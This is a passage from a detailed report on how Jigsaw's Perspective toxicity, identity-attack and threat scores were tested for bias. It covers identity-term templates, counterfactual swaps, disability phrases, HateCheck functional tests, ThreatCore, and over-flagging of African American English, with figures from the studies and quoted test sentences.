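The example also shows the flaw in pinned AUC, which is 0.89 for this group. If the test set had contained only 4 harmless comments about the group instead of 40, with 3 of them scoring 0.85, the model would still flag three quarters of them and BPSN AUC would stay at 0.25. But pinned AUC would rise to 0.98 because these comments would make up less of the mixture.

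### What the new measures found in Perspective

Borkan and colleagues applied the measures to the live service's toxicity score. They compared version 1, from 2017, with version 6, the latest when they published in March 2019. Jigsaw had trained version 6 with added harmless text, as Dixon and colleagues had proposed. The figures below are BPSN AUCs on template sentences.

| Term | Version 1 | Version 6 |
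|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| transgender | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| heterosexual | 0.96 | 1.00 |

In version 1, a harmless sentence containing "homosexual" scored higher than a toxic sentence about another group more often than not. Subgroup AUC, which compares only sentences about the same group, did not reveal this problem, since it was at least 0.98 for each of the 20 worst-performing terms. Version 6 was much better, although harmless sentences containing "gay" still scored higher than toxic sentences about other groups in about one pair in six.

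Harmless sentences about some groups also kept scoring higher than other harmless sentences. Borkan and colleagues measured this with the average equality gap, which for harmless text is the probability that a random sentence about the group outscores a random other sentence, minus one half. Zero is ideal and 0.5 is the maximum. The gap for "gay" barely changed between versions, from 0.48 to 0.47, so harmless "gay" sentences still scored higher about 97% of the time. The gap for "black" rose from 0.26 to 0.32, or from 76% to 82% of the time, even though BPSN AUC for "black" was at least 0.99 in both versions.

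A moderator with a well-chosen threshold may never notice that harmless comments mentioning Black people score slightly too high, but a researcher who averages thousands of scores could mistake this bias for a difference in behaviour.

Template sentences are simple, so Borkan and colleagues also tested on real comments from the Civil Comments data. The errors were larger and more varied there, but the groups with the worst results on templates also had the worst results on real comments. Version 6 improved on version 1 for most groups in comments shorter than 100 characters, where Jigsaw had added the most harmless text. Results changed much less across comments of all lengths. Jigsaw had added no harmless text about Black and Asian people, and results for comments about them did not improve even when the comments were short.

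### Changing only the group

A tester can also replace the group named in a text and measure how much the score changes. The original and altered texts form a counterfactual pair. The tester does not need toxicity labels, only a reason to think both texts deserve the same score.

Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, used it on models that they had trained on Jigsaw's Wikipedia data. Their uncorrected model gave "Some people are gay" 0.98 and "Some people are straight" 0.02. With Muslim, Jewish and Christian in the same place, the scores were 0.46, 0.28 and 0.04. For *n* pairs, where *f* is the score, *x* the original and *x′* the altered text, the average gap is

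gap = (1/*n*) Σ |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x′*)|.

The four swaps from "gay" change the score by 0.96, 0.52, 0.70 and 0.94, so the average gap for that sentence is 0.78. Across real harmless comments of at most ten words, the uncorrected model's average gap was 0.14. A tester can find out which group gets higher scores by leaving out the absolute values and always subtracting in the same direction. But increases and decreases can then cancel out, so an average near zero may hide large changes in individual texts.

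The method fails when changing the group also changes what the text means. Garg and colleagues give the example of "That's so gay", a common insult, and "That's so straight", which is not an insult. An ideal classifier would score them differently. They partly address this by testing harmless texts separately, since a swap is more likely to change the meaning of an attack. But a harmless text about "black power" can still become toxic when the swap turns it into "white power". Some swaps also need more than one word changed, as when "Christians go to church" becomes "Jews go to temple". Someone therefore has to read the pairs, or write templates in which the meaning stays the same.

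A small gap between the scores for different identity terms also does not show that a model avoids false positives. Garg and colleagues trained one model with every listed identity term replaced by the same placeholder, so its gap for those terms was exactly zero. But it gave both "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" a score of 0.61, rating two harmless sentences as probably toxic.

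Another method penalised the model during training whenever a swap changed its output. At the strongest setting, the gap on harmless comments fell to 0.002 and both sentences scored 0.14. But among test comments with identity terms, the model missed 83 toxic ones that the uncorrected model had caught, and caught only 20 that the uncorrected model had missed. In 27 of the 83, an author judged that changing the group would change whether the comment was toxic. The penalty had made the model ignore identity terms even where they affected toxicity. It also did little for terms left out of training, where the gap was 0.076, compared with 0.091 without correction. A tester should therefore include some terms that the developer did not use and check for missed attacks as well as false positives.

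### Names and disabilities

The same kind of test works for anything a sentence can name. *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2019) used the names of famous people. The toxicity model it tested gave "I hate Justin Timberlake" 0.90 and "I hate Rihanna" 0.69. The paper does not identify the model, so the results may not apply to Perspective.

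For the main test, researchers drew 1,000 comments containing "he" or "she" from each of four sources on Facebook, Reddit and a fitness forum. They replaced the pronoun in each comment with the names of controversial people. The gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring versions of a comment averaged 0.10 to 0.12. On Reddit comments, some names raised the score by more than 0.03 on average and others lowered it by almost 0.02.

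Even small changes in score can move comments across a threshold. Prabhakaran and colleagues compared the comments flagged before a swap with those flagged after it. Of the comments flagged before or after the swap, about 10% to 40% were flagged only once, depending on the threshold. For example, if a model flags 100 comments each time and 80 are the same, 120 comments are flagged at least once, and 40 of those (33%) have changed label.

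The researchers chose controversial names because a model was more likely to have learned associations with them, so ordinary names might have less effect. They also point out that names can carry meaning, so "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi" should not get the same score. They suggest that users who cannot retrain a model score several versions of a text with different names and average the results.

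*Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities* (Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2020) gives examples that provide direct evidence of how mentions of disability affect Perspective's toxicity score.

| Ending of a sentence that starts "I am" | Toxicity score |
|---|---|
| a tall person | 0.03 |
| a person | 0.08 |
| a blind person | 0.39 |
| a deaf person | 0.44 |
| a person with mental illness | 0.62 |

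"Tall" is a useful control because it shows that adding a description does not by itself raise the score. The team then replaced "he" or "she" in 1,000 Reddit sentences with 56 phrases for people with disabilities. Phrases that US guidelines recommend, such as "a blind person", raised the score by 0.007 on average, compared with 0.057 for phrases they advise against, such as "an insane person".

The average for recommended phrases is tiny compared with the differences in the table, likely in part because most real sentences contain other words that influence the score, while "I am a deaf person" has almost nothing else. The fault may therefore do the most harm in short statements about oneself. Increases and decreases can also cancel out in the average, and Hutchinson and colleagues found larger effects for some types of disability. The higher average for discouraged phrases is harder to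 call an error, since some readers would find "an insane person" insulting.

The cause may again lie in the training data. In the Civil Comments data, 21% of the 4,889 comments that mention mental illness were toxic, compared with 8% of all comments. Words such as "homeless", "guns" and "drugs" were also unusually common in these comments, so a model could learn to link mental illness with unpleasant topics as well as with insults. *Identification of Bias Against People with Disabilities in Sentiment Analysis* (2021), a later study of Reddit and Twitter discussions, also found bias against people with disabilities in toxicity classifiers.

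### How Jigsaw responded

Jigsaw published the fault, its attempted fix and the data others needed to test for it, which Hartmann and colleagues call rare among commercial providers. Jigsaw also released a model card, a short standard document describing what a model is for and how well it works for different groups. The card appeared in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) and compared versions 1 and 5 of the toxicity score. Version 1 did badly on "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual", and version 5 treated the terms more equally. The card used pinned AUC on template sentences. The measure's main flaw matters less there because every group has the same mix of toxic and harmless texts. According to the card, the templates covered "only a small set of very specific comments".

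In 2019 Jigsaw ran a competition on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning contests, using the Civil Comments data. Entrants' scores combined overall AUC with the three measures from Borkan and colleagues, so a model could not win on overall AUC alone. More than 3,000 teams took part. According to Conversation AI, the winners used BERT models and weighted each training comment according to the identities it mentioned.

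Jigsaw's later documentation gives AUCs of 0.96 to 1.0 for every identity term in its English template test. *Detoxifying Language Models with a Toxic Corpus* takes this as evidence that the score treats identity groups without bias. Whether the figures support that depends on which AUC Jigsaw calculated, which the paper does not specify. BPSN AUCs this high would mean that "gay" had improved a lot since version 6, but subgroup AUCs this high would be no better than those of version 1, which had the fault. Another reason for caution is that this English model was distilled from BERT. Jigsaw's research page lists a study which found that distilled models often have hidden drawbacks, especially identity-based bias.

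To test the 2022 multilingual model, Lees and colleagues had native speakers write templates in 12 languages, which produced about two million sentences. Most values on the three measures were above 0.7. That is a low threshold, since a BPSN AUC of 0.7 means that three pairs in ten are in the wrong order. For the Korean and Japanese words for "homosexual", BPSN AUC was 0.5 or lower, as bad as the English result for "homosexual" and "gay" in 2017. Lees and colleagues concluded that the model needed further work to remove bias. These results are for the smaller version of the model, but Jigsaw deployed the larger one.

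Google employees carried out most of these tests, often on models or terms they had chosen themselves. Hartmann and colleagues write that outsiders could measure such disparities but not explain them. They also warn against concluding that Perspective was worse than closed services that published less. A 2024 audit of five moderation services found these false positives less often in Perspective than in its rivals.

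### Which model each figure describes

All of these tests used a toxicity score, and none used identity attack or threat. They covered several different models.

| Source | Model tested |
|---|---|
| Dixon and colleagues | Jigsaw's research models of 2017, trained on Wikipedia comments |
| Garg and colleagues | Their own models of 2018, trained on Wikipedia comments |
| *Model Cards for Model Reporting* | Perspective versions 1 (2017) and 5 (2018) |
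| Borkan and colleagues | Perspective versions 1 (2017) and 6 (in use by March 2019) |
| Prabhakaran and colleagues | An unidentified toxicity model, 2019 |
| Hutchinson and colleagues | Perspective in 2020 or earlier, version not stated |
| *Detoxifying Language Models with a Toxic Corpus* | Perspective's later English model, as documented by Jigsaw |
| Lees and colleagues | The smaller multilingual model of 2022, which did not score English in the live service |

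The well-known failures on "gay" and "homosexual" come from 2017, so researchers should not cite them to describe Perspective in 2026. For English scores from 2019 onwards, the most detailed results are for version 6, which still scored harmless sentences about some groups higher than other harmless sentences. A researcher who relies on these later scores should run a template test on the version that produced them if possible, and otherwise have people label a sample of the comments that mention each group.

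## Testing the identity attack and threat sub-scores sentence by sentence

An average error rate doesn't show which sentences a scorer gets wrong. Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau (2025), in *Something Just Like TRuST*, ran Perspective's toxicity score on 982 texts, most of them about social groups. Accuracy was only 0.50, even at the threshold (0.20) that had worked best on a separate sample. With a precision of 0.48 and recall of 0.77, this implies that Perspective flagged about three quarters of the harmless texts. The cause might be swearing, identity terms, quoted abuse or something else, and each would need a different remedy.

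A functional test is a set of short texts with agreed labels that checks a single ability, such as recognising that "I don't hate trans people" is not hateful. The method comes from software engineering, where testers compare a program's outputs with the expected ones. They don't need to see the code, so outsiders can use the method on a closed service. Functional tests also provide the most detailed evidence on the identity attack score, which the identity-term tests of Jigsaw's models left out.

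### How HateCheck works

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built *HATECHECK*, a set of 29 functional tests for hate speech detectors. They chose what to test from 59 candidate abilities, drawn from earlier research and interviews with 21 employees of 16 non-governmental organisations that deal with online hate. Several interviewees worried that moderation systems penalise people who quote abuse to condemn it, so the team wrote tests for such quotations. They left out humour because people disagree too much about when a joke is hateful.

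Eighteen of the tests contain hateful sentences and 11 contain harmless ones. Each harmless sentence differs as little as possible from a hateful one, as "I love immigrants" does from "I hate immigrants". The team made most of the sentences by filling templates with seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Five trained annotators labelled each case. If fewer than four agreed with the intended label, the team removed the case and everything else from the same template, which left 3,728 cases.

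Röttger and colleagues tested Perspective in December 2020. They used the identity attack score because its definition was close to their own definition of hate speech, and they set the threshold at 0.5.

### Where the identity attack score failed

The identity attack score classified 76.6% of the cases correctly. Calling every case hateful would have been correct for 68.8%, the share of hateful cases in the set. The score classified 89.5% of the hateful cases correctly, but only 48.2% of the harmless ones. The table lists the harmless tests, with a group named where HateCheck uses a placeholder. The false positive rate is 100% minus the accuracy.

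| Harmless test | Example | Cases | Accuracy | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negated hate | "No Muslim deserves to die." | 133 | 3.8% | 96.2% |
| Denouncement that quotes hate | "Statements like 'immigrants are scum' are deeply hurtful." | 173 | 15.6% | 84.4% |
| Denouncement that refers to hate | "You have to stop calling women disgusting." | 141 | 18.4% | 81.6% |
| Reclaimed slur | A speaker proudly applies a slur to themselves | 81 | 28.4% | 71.6% |
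| Positive statement about a group | "I love immigrants." | 189 | 54.0% | 46.0% |
| Attack on a non-protected group | "Artists are parasites to our society." | 62 | 62.9% | 37.1% |
| Innocent word that is also a slur | "I had this queer feeling we were being watched." | 30 | 63.3% | 36.7% |
| Neutral statement about a group | "I live with two Muslims." | 126 | 84.1% | 15.9% |
| Abuse of an individual | "You make me sick." | 65 | 84.6% | 15.4% |
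| Abuse of an object | "I really can't stand cauliflower." | 65 | 95.4% | 4.6% |
| Profanity with no target | "I wish someone could get me the f*ck out of here." | 100 | 98.0% | 2.0% |

Negated hate and the two kinds of denouncement make up 38% of the harmless cases but 65% of the false positives. The overall false positive rate of 51.8% therefore depends heavily on how many such sentences the team wrote, and it does not estimate the rate on any real forum. A forum where people often argue against racism would probably have a higher rate than one where the subject never comes up.

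Among the hateful sentences, the score flagged all 133 direct threats against groups, such as "I am going to shoot the next [group member] I see". It also flagged every call to get rid of a group and every hateful sentence with profanity. It was weakest on hate expressed through slurs, where it flagged 66.0%, and on hateful sentences with digits or symbols in place of letters, where it flagged 68.2%.

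A crude rule would produce much of this pattern. Suppose a scorer adds 0.3 for naming a group and 0.4 for a hostile word, ignores everything else, and flags totals above 0.5. "I hate immigrants" and "No immigrant deserves to die" both get 0.7 and are flagged. "I live with two immigrants" gets 0.3 and the complaint about cauliflower gets 0.4, so both pass. Perspective's model was far more complex, but its errors look similar. Sentences with only a group's name or only a hostile word often passed, while those with both were nearly always flagged, even when the rest of the sentence reversed the meaning.

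HateCheck also has hateful sentences that negate something positive, such as "[Group] lives do not matter". The score flagged 96.4% of these, but it flagged 96.2% of the harmless negated sentences too, so its high accuracy on the hateful ones is no evidence that the model can handle negation.

The crude rule does not explain why the score flagged nearly half of the positive statements. It may have done so because "[Group] are great" has the same form as many attacks, which also make sweeping claims about a whole group. HateCheck cannot settle this because, as Röttger and colleagues point out, such tests give only indirect evidence about causes, which could lie in the training data or the model's design.

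Results for slurs depend on the word. The score flagged all 51 reclaimed uses of two anti-gay slurs and one form of the N-word, but only 4 of the 15 reclaimed uses of "bitch". The overall accuracy implies that it flagged only 3 of the 15 reclaimed uses of "queer". It flagged reclaimed slurs slightly more often than hateful ones (71.6% against 66.0%), although the two tests may not contain the same mix of words. A count of identity attacks could therefore be too high for a community whose members use such words among themselves.

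HateCheck counts "Artists are parasites to our society" as harmless because artists are not a protected group, but Jigsaw's definition makes no such exception, so some of the 37.1% may be correct under it. The cases are also not all independent. The 133 negated sentences probably come from 19 templates with seven groups each, so one awkward template can produce seven errors. This matters more for the smaller gaps than for the 96% error rate.

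Later evidence from text written by language models also fits the idea of combined cues. For *HateBench*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) had six models write about 34 identity groups and labelled 7,838 of the texts by hand. They list Perspective with the definition of identity attack, so they presumably used that score. Its F1, averaged over the hateful and harmless classes, was 0.821. It wrongly flagged 18.5% of the harmless texts by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and 53.7% of those by GPT-4.

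Shen and colleagues partly attribute this to swearing, which appeared in 17% of GPT-3.5's harmless texts and 53% of GPT-4's. GPT-4's texts were also less fluent and more varied, so swearing may not explain the whole difference. In HateCheck, swearing in sentences that mentioned no group caused almost no false positives. HateBench's prompts always concerned a group, and praise such as "f**king amazing" would put a swear word next to the group's name.

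Passing a functional test proves less than failing one. The perfect result on direct threats means only that the score had no trouble with those particular sentences, which state their hostility openly. HateCheck's sentences are also short, averaging about nine words. Indirect hostility is much harder to detect. Even after Lees and colleagues trained Jigsaw's multilingual model further on a dataset of "covert" toxicity, such as microaggressions (small, often veiled slights), its AUC was only 0.607. That was a toxicity model, but the result shows that doing well on open abuse doesn't guarantee doing well on veiled abuse.

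### Differences between the groups named

HateCheck found no sign that Perspective treated the seven groups unequally, since accuracy was between 79.6% and 80.8% for all of them. A later study of the same score found large differences.

Jin, Wanner and Koya (2024), in *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities*, used HateCheck's templates to measure how far the group's name alone moves the score. This is the same substitution method that testers had applied to toxicity scores. They took 333 templates, each with one version for every group, and left out those with slurs aimed at a particular group. That gave 2,331 sentences. For each group *g*, they calculated

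shift(*g*) = (1/333) Σ (*s*(*t*, *g*) − *m*(*t*)),

where *s*(*t*, *g*) is the score of template *t* with that group's name in it and *m*(*t*) is the median score of the template's seven versions. If a sentence scores 0.65 with "Muslims" and the median version scores 0.55, for example, that template contributes 0.10 to the sum for Muslims.

Perspective's identity attack scores shifted up for gay people, Black people and Muslims, and down for women and disabled people. Scores from the four other models in the study shifted in the same directions. One of these models, ToxDect-roberta, had the largest shift, about 0.34 upwards for Black people, even though its makers had trained it to reduce bias.

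The downward shift for disabled people could be consistent with the finding by Hutchinson and colleagues that phrases such as "a deaf person" raised Perspective's toxicity score. They compared sentences that mention a disability with sentences that mention no group, whereas Jin and colleagues compared groups with each other. Naming disabled people could raise a score compared with naming no group, but by less than naming Muslims would. The two studies also used different scores.

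To test how the shifts affect detection in more natural text, the team used the dataset from *GPT-HATECHECK*, for which Jin, Wanner and Shvets (2024) had asked GPT-3.5 to write new sentences for 24 of HateCheck's 29 tests. A second model checked whether each sentence fitted its label and its test, which cut 5,874 candidates to 4,731. The new sentences contain stereotypes specific to each group, while HateCheck's templates use the same wording for every group.

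The checking missed some errors. One text printed as a harmless example calls for all heterosexuals to be "eradicated from society", and an example of a reclaimed slur, "I love being a proud trans individual!", contains no slur. Crowdworkers rated the quality of the sentences as high overall, but the dataset's labels are less reliable than HateCheck's.

The table gives each model's recall on the hateful texts about each group. The "adjusted" column shows recall after Jin and colleagues subtracted each group's shift from Perspective's scores. Llama Guard 3 is a safety classifier that Meta built from its Llama language models. The study included versions with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

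| Group | Perspective | Perspective, adjusted | Llama Guard 3, 1B | Llama Guard 3, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| Immigrants | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Women | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Trans people | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Gay people | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Muslims | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Black people | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

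At a threshold of 0.5, Perspective missed 45% of the hateful texts about disabled people and 3% of those about Black people. If both groups received the same number of identity attacks, a researcher who counted them with this score would find fewer against disabled people.

The adjustment shrank the gap between disabled and Black people from 42 percentage points to 9, so most of it came from the group's name and not from what the texts said. Recall for hateful texts about immigrants was still only 0.69. Their wording may explain part of the remaining gap, because common phrases such as "a drain on our economy" and "go back to where you came from" contain no slur or obvious insult. Subtracting a shift is equivalent to using a different threshold for each group, which a user can do only after working out which group each text is about.

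The larger Llama Guard caught more hateful texts than Perspective for every group, with an average recall of 0.92 against 0.78 and slightly better precision (0.98 against 0.95). It still missed 21% of the hateful texts about immigrants. Subtracting the shifts made almost no difference to either version of Llama Guard, because nearly all their scores were close to 0 or 1, so a small change seldom moved one across the threshold.

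HateCheck could have found the same accuracy for every group because its figure combines hateful and harmless cases. A higher score makes hateful texts more likely to be classified correctly and harmless texts less likely, so the two effects can cancel out. An invented example with 60 hateful and 40 harmless texts about each group shows how this can happen.

| | Hateful texts flagged | Harmless texts passed | Accuracy |
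|---|---|---|---|
| Group whose scores shift up | 58 of 60 | 22 of 40 | 80% |
| Group whose scores shift down | 48 of 60 | 32 of 40 | 80% |

Accuracy is 80% for both groups, but the first has a false negative rate of 3% and a false positive rate of 45%, while both rates are 20% for the second. A second explanation is that HateCheck's hateful sentences are so blatant that most score well above 0.5 whichever group they name, so a modest shift in score changes few labels. The service may also have changed between the two tests. HateCheck's published figures by group don't show which explanation is right, but anyone can download the cases and calculate the two error rates for each group.

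Jin and colleagues also compared identity attack with toxicity on the new sentences, and identity attack was more accurate for all seven groups. Switching from toxicity to identity attack raised accuracy from 0.75 to 0.88 on texts about Black people and from 0.56 to 0.69 on texts about immigrants, but only from 0.70 to 0.71 on texts about disabled people. The two scores disagreed most on harmless texts with a high toxicity score and a low identity attack score, such as swearing and insults aimed at an individual. Identity attack is therefore the better measure of hate speech.

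### Quoting hate and using it

Philosophers distinguish between using words and mentioning them. Someone who shouts a slur at a stranger is using it, while the stranger is only mentioning it when they later report which word was shouted. Counterspeech often has to mention what it opposes. People who reclaim a slur, however, are using the word with another meaning. A scorer that learned to recognise quotation would therefore still get reclaimed slurs wrong.

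Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested this on hateful statements, each paired with a reply by a human expert. One reply begins "The charge that Jews are born greedy arises from medieval stereotypes". Judging by the percentages in the paper, there were about 90 texts of each kind, so the figures below have wide margins of error, between 4 and 10 percentage points.

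| Scorer | Counterspeech flagged | Hateful statements missed |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective, identity attack | 21.1% | 33.3% |
| Perspective, toxicity | 20.0% | 36.7% |
| Perspective, insult | 4.4% | 61.1% |
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 20.0% |

Identity attack and toxicity performed about equally here. The insult score rarely flagged counterspeech, but it also missed most of the hate.

A false positive rate of 21% is far below the 82% to 84% that HateCheck found for denouncements. Jin and colleagues found that Perspective flagged 17% of harmless texts that expressed a negative emotion, such as disapproval or sadness, and 5% of those that expressed a positive one. The rates may be lower because the texts differ in style. A HateCheck denouncement consists of little more than the hateful phrase and a short objection, while an expert's reply surrounds the phrase with facts and argument. Perspective may also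 have improved after 2020. Researchers who expect a lot of counterspeech in their data should label a sample of it, since the published rates vary too much to apply to a new dataset.

Gligorić and colleagues also reduced GPT-4's errors with a prompt that explained the difference between use and mention, gave examples and asked the model to reason step by step. The share of counterspeech that GPT-4 flagged fell from 8.9% to 1.6%, and the share of hateful statements it caught fell only slightly, from 80.0% to 77.6%. Perspective's users could not add such instructions to a request.

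Without that prompt, GPT-4's errors also depended on the group under attack. It flagged 12% of the replies that countered hatred of Jewish people, 1% of those about women and none of those about disabled people. Surface cues such as identity terms therefore affected a general-purpose language model too, although GPT-4 is now several generations old.

### The threat sub-score

Perspective's perfect result on HateCheck's threats is not evidence about its threat score, because Röttger and colleagues tested those sentences with the identity attack score. For example, "I will hurt you" targets no protected group, so a low identity attack score is correct by HateCheck's standard, but a good threat score should be high.

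*ThreatCore* (Bruni, Bardazzi and Tesconi, 2026), a more recent study, is the only one that isolates the threat score. The researchers collected texts that earlier datasets had labelled as threats or something similar, and two annotators labelled them again. The study distinguishes explicit threats, which openly express an intention to do harm, from implicit threats, which convey that intention without violent words, for instance through metaphor. Implicit threats were rare, so the researchers had language models write more and checked them by hand. The table shows how many of the final 21,764 texts had a Perspective threat score above 0.7, with counts calculated from the published rates.

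| Type of text | Texts | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit threat | about 7,550 | about 1,670 | 22.1% |
| Implicit threat | about 4,920 | about 25 | 0.5% |
| Not a threat | about 9,300 | about 65 | 0.7% |

Perspective missed almost four in five explicit threats, and it was no more likely to flag an implicit threat than a text with no threat. A low threat score is therefore very poor evidence that a text is safe.

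The size of the shortfall is less certain. Bruni and colleagues report results only for a threshold of 0.7, and a lower one would catch more threats but also produce more false alarms. Language models wrote about 84% of the implicit threats, so the result for implicit threats is mostly based on artificial text. Bruni and colleagues also define threats more broadly than Jigsaw does. They count "He needs to be tortured" as a threat, although the speaker does not state an intention to torture anyone. Perspective's low score for such a sentence could be correct under Jigsaw's definition.

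Some of the trouble may come from Jigsaw's labels. Bruni and colleagues re-examined 1,457 comments from Jigsaw's public data that at least 70% of raters had labelled as threats. Of these, 325 (22%) did not meet the study's definition of a threat. If Perspective was trained on similar labels, it learned to count some hostile comments as threats even when they contain none.

Perspective's precision was 96%, so nearly all the texts it flagged were threats. But more than half of the texts in ThreatCore are threats, compared with about 0.24% of the Civil Comments. If only 0.24% of texts were threats and the error rates stayed the same, only about 7% of flags would be correct, even if every threat were explicit. That figure is probably too low, because most of ThreatCore's non-threats are hostile texts that someone had once labelled as threats, and ordinary comments should cause fewer false alarms.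 If the false positive rate were ten times lower, about 43% of flags would be correct.

Small error rates also add up when a researcher combines comments. Tabassum and colleagues scored comments from the r/Stalking forum in July 2025 and recorded whether each thread contained at least one flagged comment. If errors are independent, a false positive rate of 0.7% would give a thread of 50 harmless comments about a 30% chance of containing a false alarm. Their threshold was 0.5, so the real rate may have been higher.

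Posts from the QAnon conspiracy movement also suggest that the threat score misses indirect language. *The Gospel According to Q* (2021) scored the posts of "Q", the anonymous figure behind the movement, and found a median threat score of about 0.14, compared with 0.27 on /pol/, a political board on the forum 4chan. The paper reports that this was lower than expected, because Q's posts discuss overthrowing the government. However, nobody labelled the posts as threats or non-threats, and a post can predict an uprising without stating an intention to hurt anyone.

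No published study appears to have tested whether identity terms raise the threat score of harmless text. ThreatCore draws partly on hate speech datasets but does not break down its Perspective results by the group named. There is also no separate test of figurative violence, such as "this traffic is killing me". HateCheck's neutral and positive statements could be used to test the effect of identity terms, since none contains a threat and all should score low on threat whichever group they name. Researchers who still have access to Perspective can run this test until the service closes.

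## Testing for sensitivity to dialect

A sentence can get a high toxicity score without naming any group. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) gave Perspective two sentences that mean the same thing. "I saw him yesterday" scored 0.06 for toxicity, and "I saw his ass yesterday" scored 0.95. The second sentence is in African American English (AAE), in which "his ass" can simply mean "him".

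A test for dialect sensitivity has to change the dialect of a text and keep its meaning. The templates and word swaps that testers use for identity terms can't detect this sensitivity, because they change only the group named. Changing the dialect is harder than swapping identity terms, because dialects differ in vocabulary, grammar and spelling at once, and people disagree about whether some of the words are rude.

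### How AAE can raise a score

AAE has its own grammar. The examples below come from Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*.

| Feature | AAE | Standard American English |
|---|---|---|
| "Be" for habits | "He be working out." | "He works out regularly." |
| "Been" for the distant past | "I been knowing that." | "I have known that for a long time." |
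| No linking verb | "They walking too fast." | "They are walking too fast." |
| Multiple negation | "He don't want no teacher yelling at him." | "He doesn't want a teacher yelling at him." |
| Possessive without "'s" | "Somebody car was parked out there." | "Somebody's car was parked out there." |

African American English (AAE) has grammatical rules, and breaking them changes the meaning. "They be walking" describes a habit, while "they walking" describes something going on now. Many African Americans don't use AAE in every setting, and some people who use it are not African American, so testing for sensitivity to dialect is not quite the same as testing for sensitivity to race.

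A scorer can learn to treat "ass" as a sign of toxicity in the same way that early versions of Perspective learned to treat "gay" as one. It may also learn this from wrong labels. Raters mostly labeled comments containing "gay" correctly, but a rater who doesn't know that "his ass" can mean "him" in African American English (AAE) may see an insult where there is none. A test on held-out comments labeled by the same raters would then count the model's mistakes as correct answers.

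Spelling may also affect scores. *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, Nery and colleagues, 2024) reports that Perspective scored "I can't forget you" at 0.04 and "Cant fuhgit you" at 0.24. Neither sentence contains a swear word, although a model might treat "fuhgit" as a disguised one.

### Dialect and the labels in two datasets

Sap's team looked for wrong labels in two collections of tweets that crowdworkers had rated. They estimated each tweet's dialect with a model that other researchers had trained on 60 million tweets by linking the words people used to census figures for the places they tweeted from. The model gives a probability that a tweet is in AAE, and the team correlated this probability with the labels.

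| Dataset | Label | Correlation with AAE |
|---|---|---|
| 24,783 tweets | Offensive | 0.42 |
| | Hate speech | −0.06 |
| | Neither | −0.41 |
| 99,996 tweets | Abusive | 0.35 |
| | Hateful | 0.14 |
| | None of the categories | −0.31 |

Crowdworkers were more likely to call a tweet offensive or abusive if it looked like African American English (AAE). To check whether a single word was responsible, the researchers removed the tweets containing each word in turn. Almost all the correlations between AAE and the labels remained. The exception was the "hateful" label, whose correlation with AAE fell from 0.14 to 0.05 without the tweets containing two forms of the N-word.

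The team then trained a classifier on each dataset and compared its errors on AAE tweets with those on tweets in white-aligned English, the English typical of mostly white areas.

| Error | AAE | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| First classifier wrongly predicted "offensive" | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| First classifier wrongly predicted "neither" | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| Second classifier wrongly predicted "abusive" | 26.0% | 4.5% |
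| Second classifier wrongly predicted "none" | 4.2% | 30.5% |

Each figure is a share of the tweets without the label in question. The classifiers flagged too much AAE, and they also let through more of the white-aligned tweets that raters had put in another category. The 46.3% is unlikely to hold for ordinary conversation. The first dataset came from a Twitter search for terms on a hate speech list, so even its harmless tweets tend to contain a suspicious word.

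On general collections of tweets, the gap was smaller but still large. The first classifier gave AAE tweets an average probability of 38.7% of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for white-aligned tweets. In a collection whose authors had reported their own race, the averages were 20.0% for African American authors and 13.5% for white authors. The gap would be smaller by race than by dialect if many of the African American authors' tweets were not in AAE.

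### What the study found about Perspective

The paper gives only correlations for Perspective, not error rates, although Fortune (2019) reported that the researchers had tested it "in the same manner" as their own model. The team collected Perspective's toxicity scores in December 2018 for both labelled datasets and for 100,000 random tweets from each of the two general collections.

| Tweets | Toxicity score correlated with | Correlation |
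|---|---|---|
| First labelled dataset | AAE | 0.31 |
| Second labelled dataset | AAE | 0.45 |
| Random tweets | AAE | 0.06 |
| Random tweets with self-reported race | African American author | 0.04 |

The first two correlations are much higher, probably in part because people used searches for slurs and swear words to build those datasets. Such searches find the AAE tweets that contain these words, and Perspective gives the words high scores in any dialect.

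The low correlations in random tweets, however, make the gap look smaller than it is. When a group writes a small share *p* of the tweets, even a clear difference in its average score produces a weak correlation *r*. The difference, in standard deviations of the score, is

gap = *r* / √(*p*(1 − *p*)).

African Americans made up 9% of the people who reported their race. If they also wrote 9% of the tweets, a correlation of 0.042 means that their tweets scored about 0.15 standard deviations higher on average than everyone else's. This gap is modest but large enough to matter when a study compares averages.

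### Raters who know the dialect

If raters mislabel AAE because they don't recognise it, telling them the dialect should change their answers. Sap and colleagues tested this with 1,351 tweets from the two labelled datasets. A control group of crowdworkers saw only the tweet, a second also saw its estimated dialect, and a third saw the tweet and the likely race of its author. Five workers in each group judged each tweet, answering "no" (0), "maybe" (0.5) or "yes" (1).

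| Average rating of AAE tweets | Control | Told the dialect | Told the likely race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could be offensive to anyone | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Offensive to you | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

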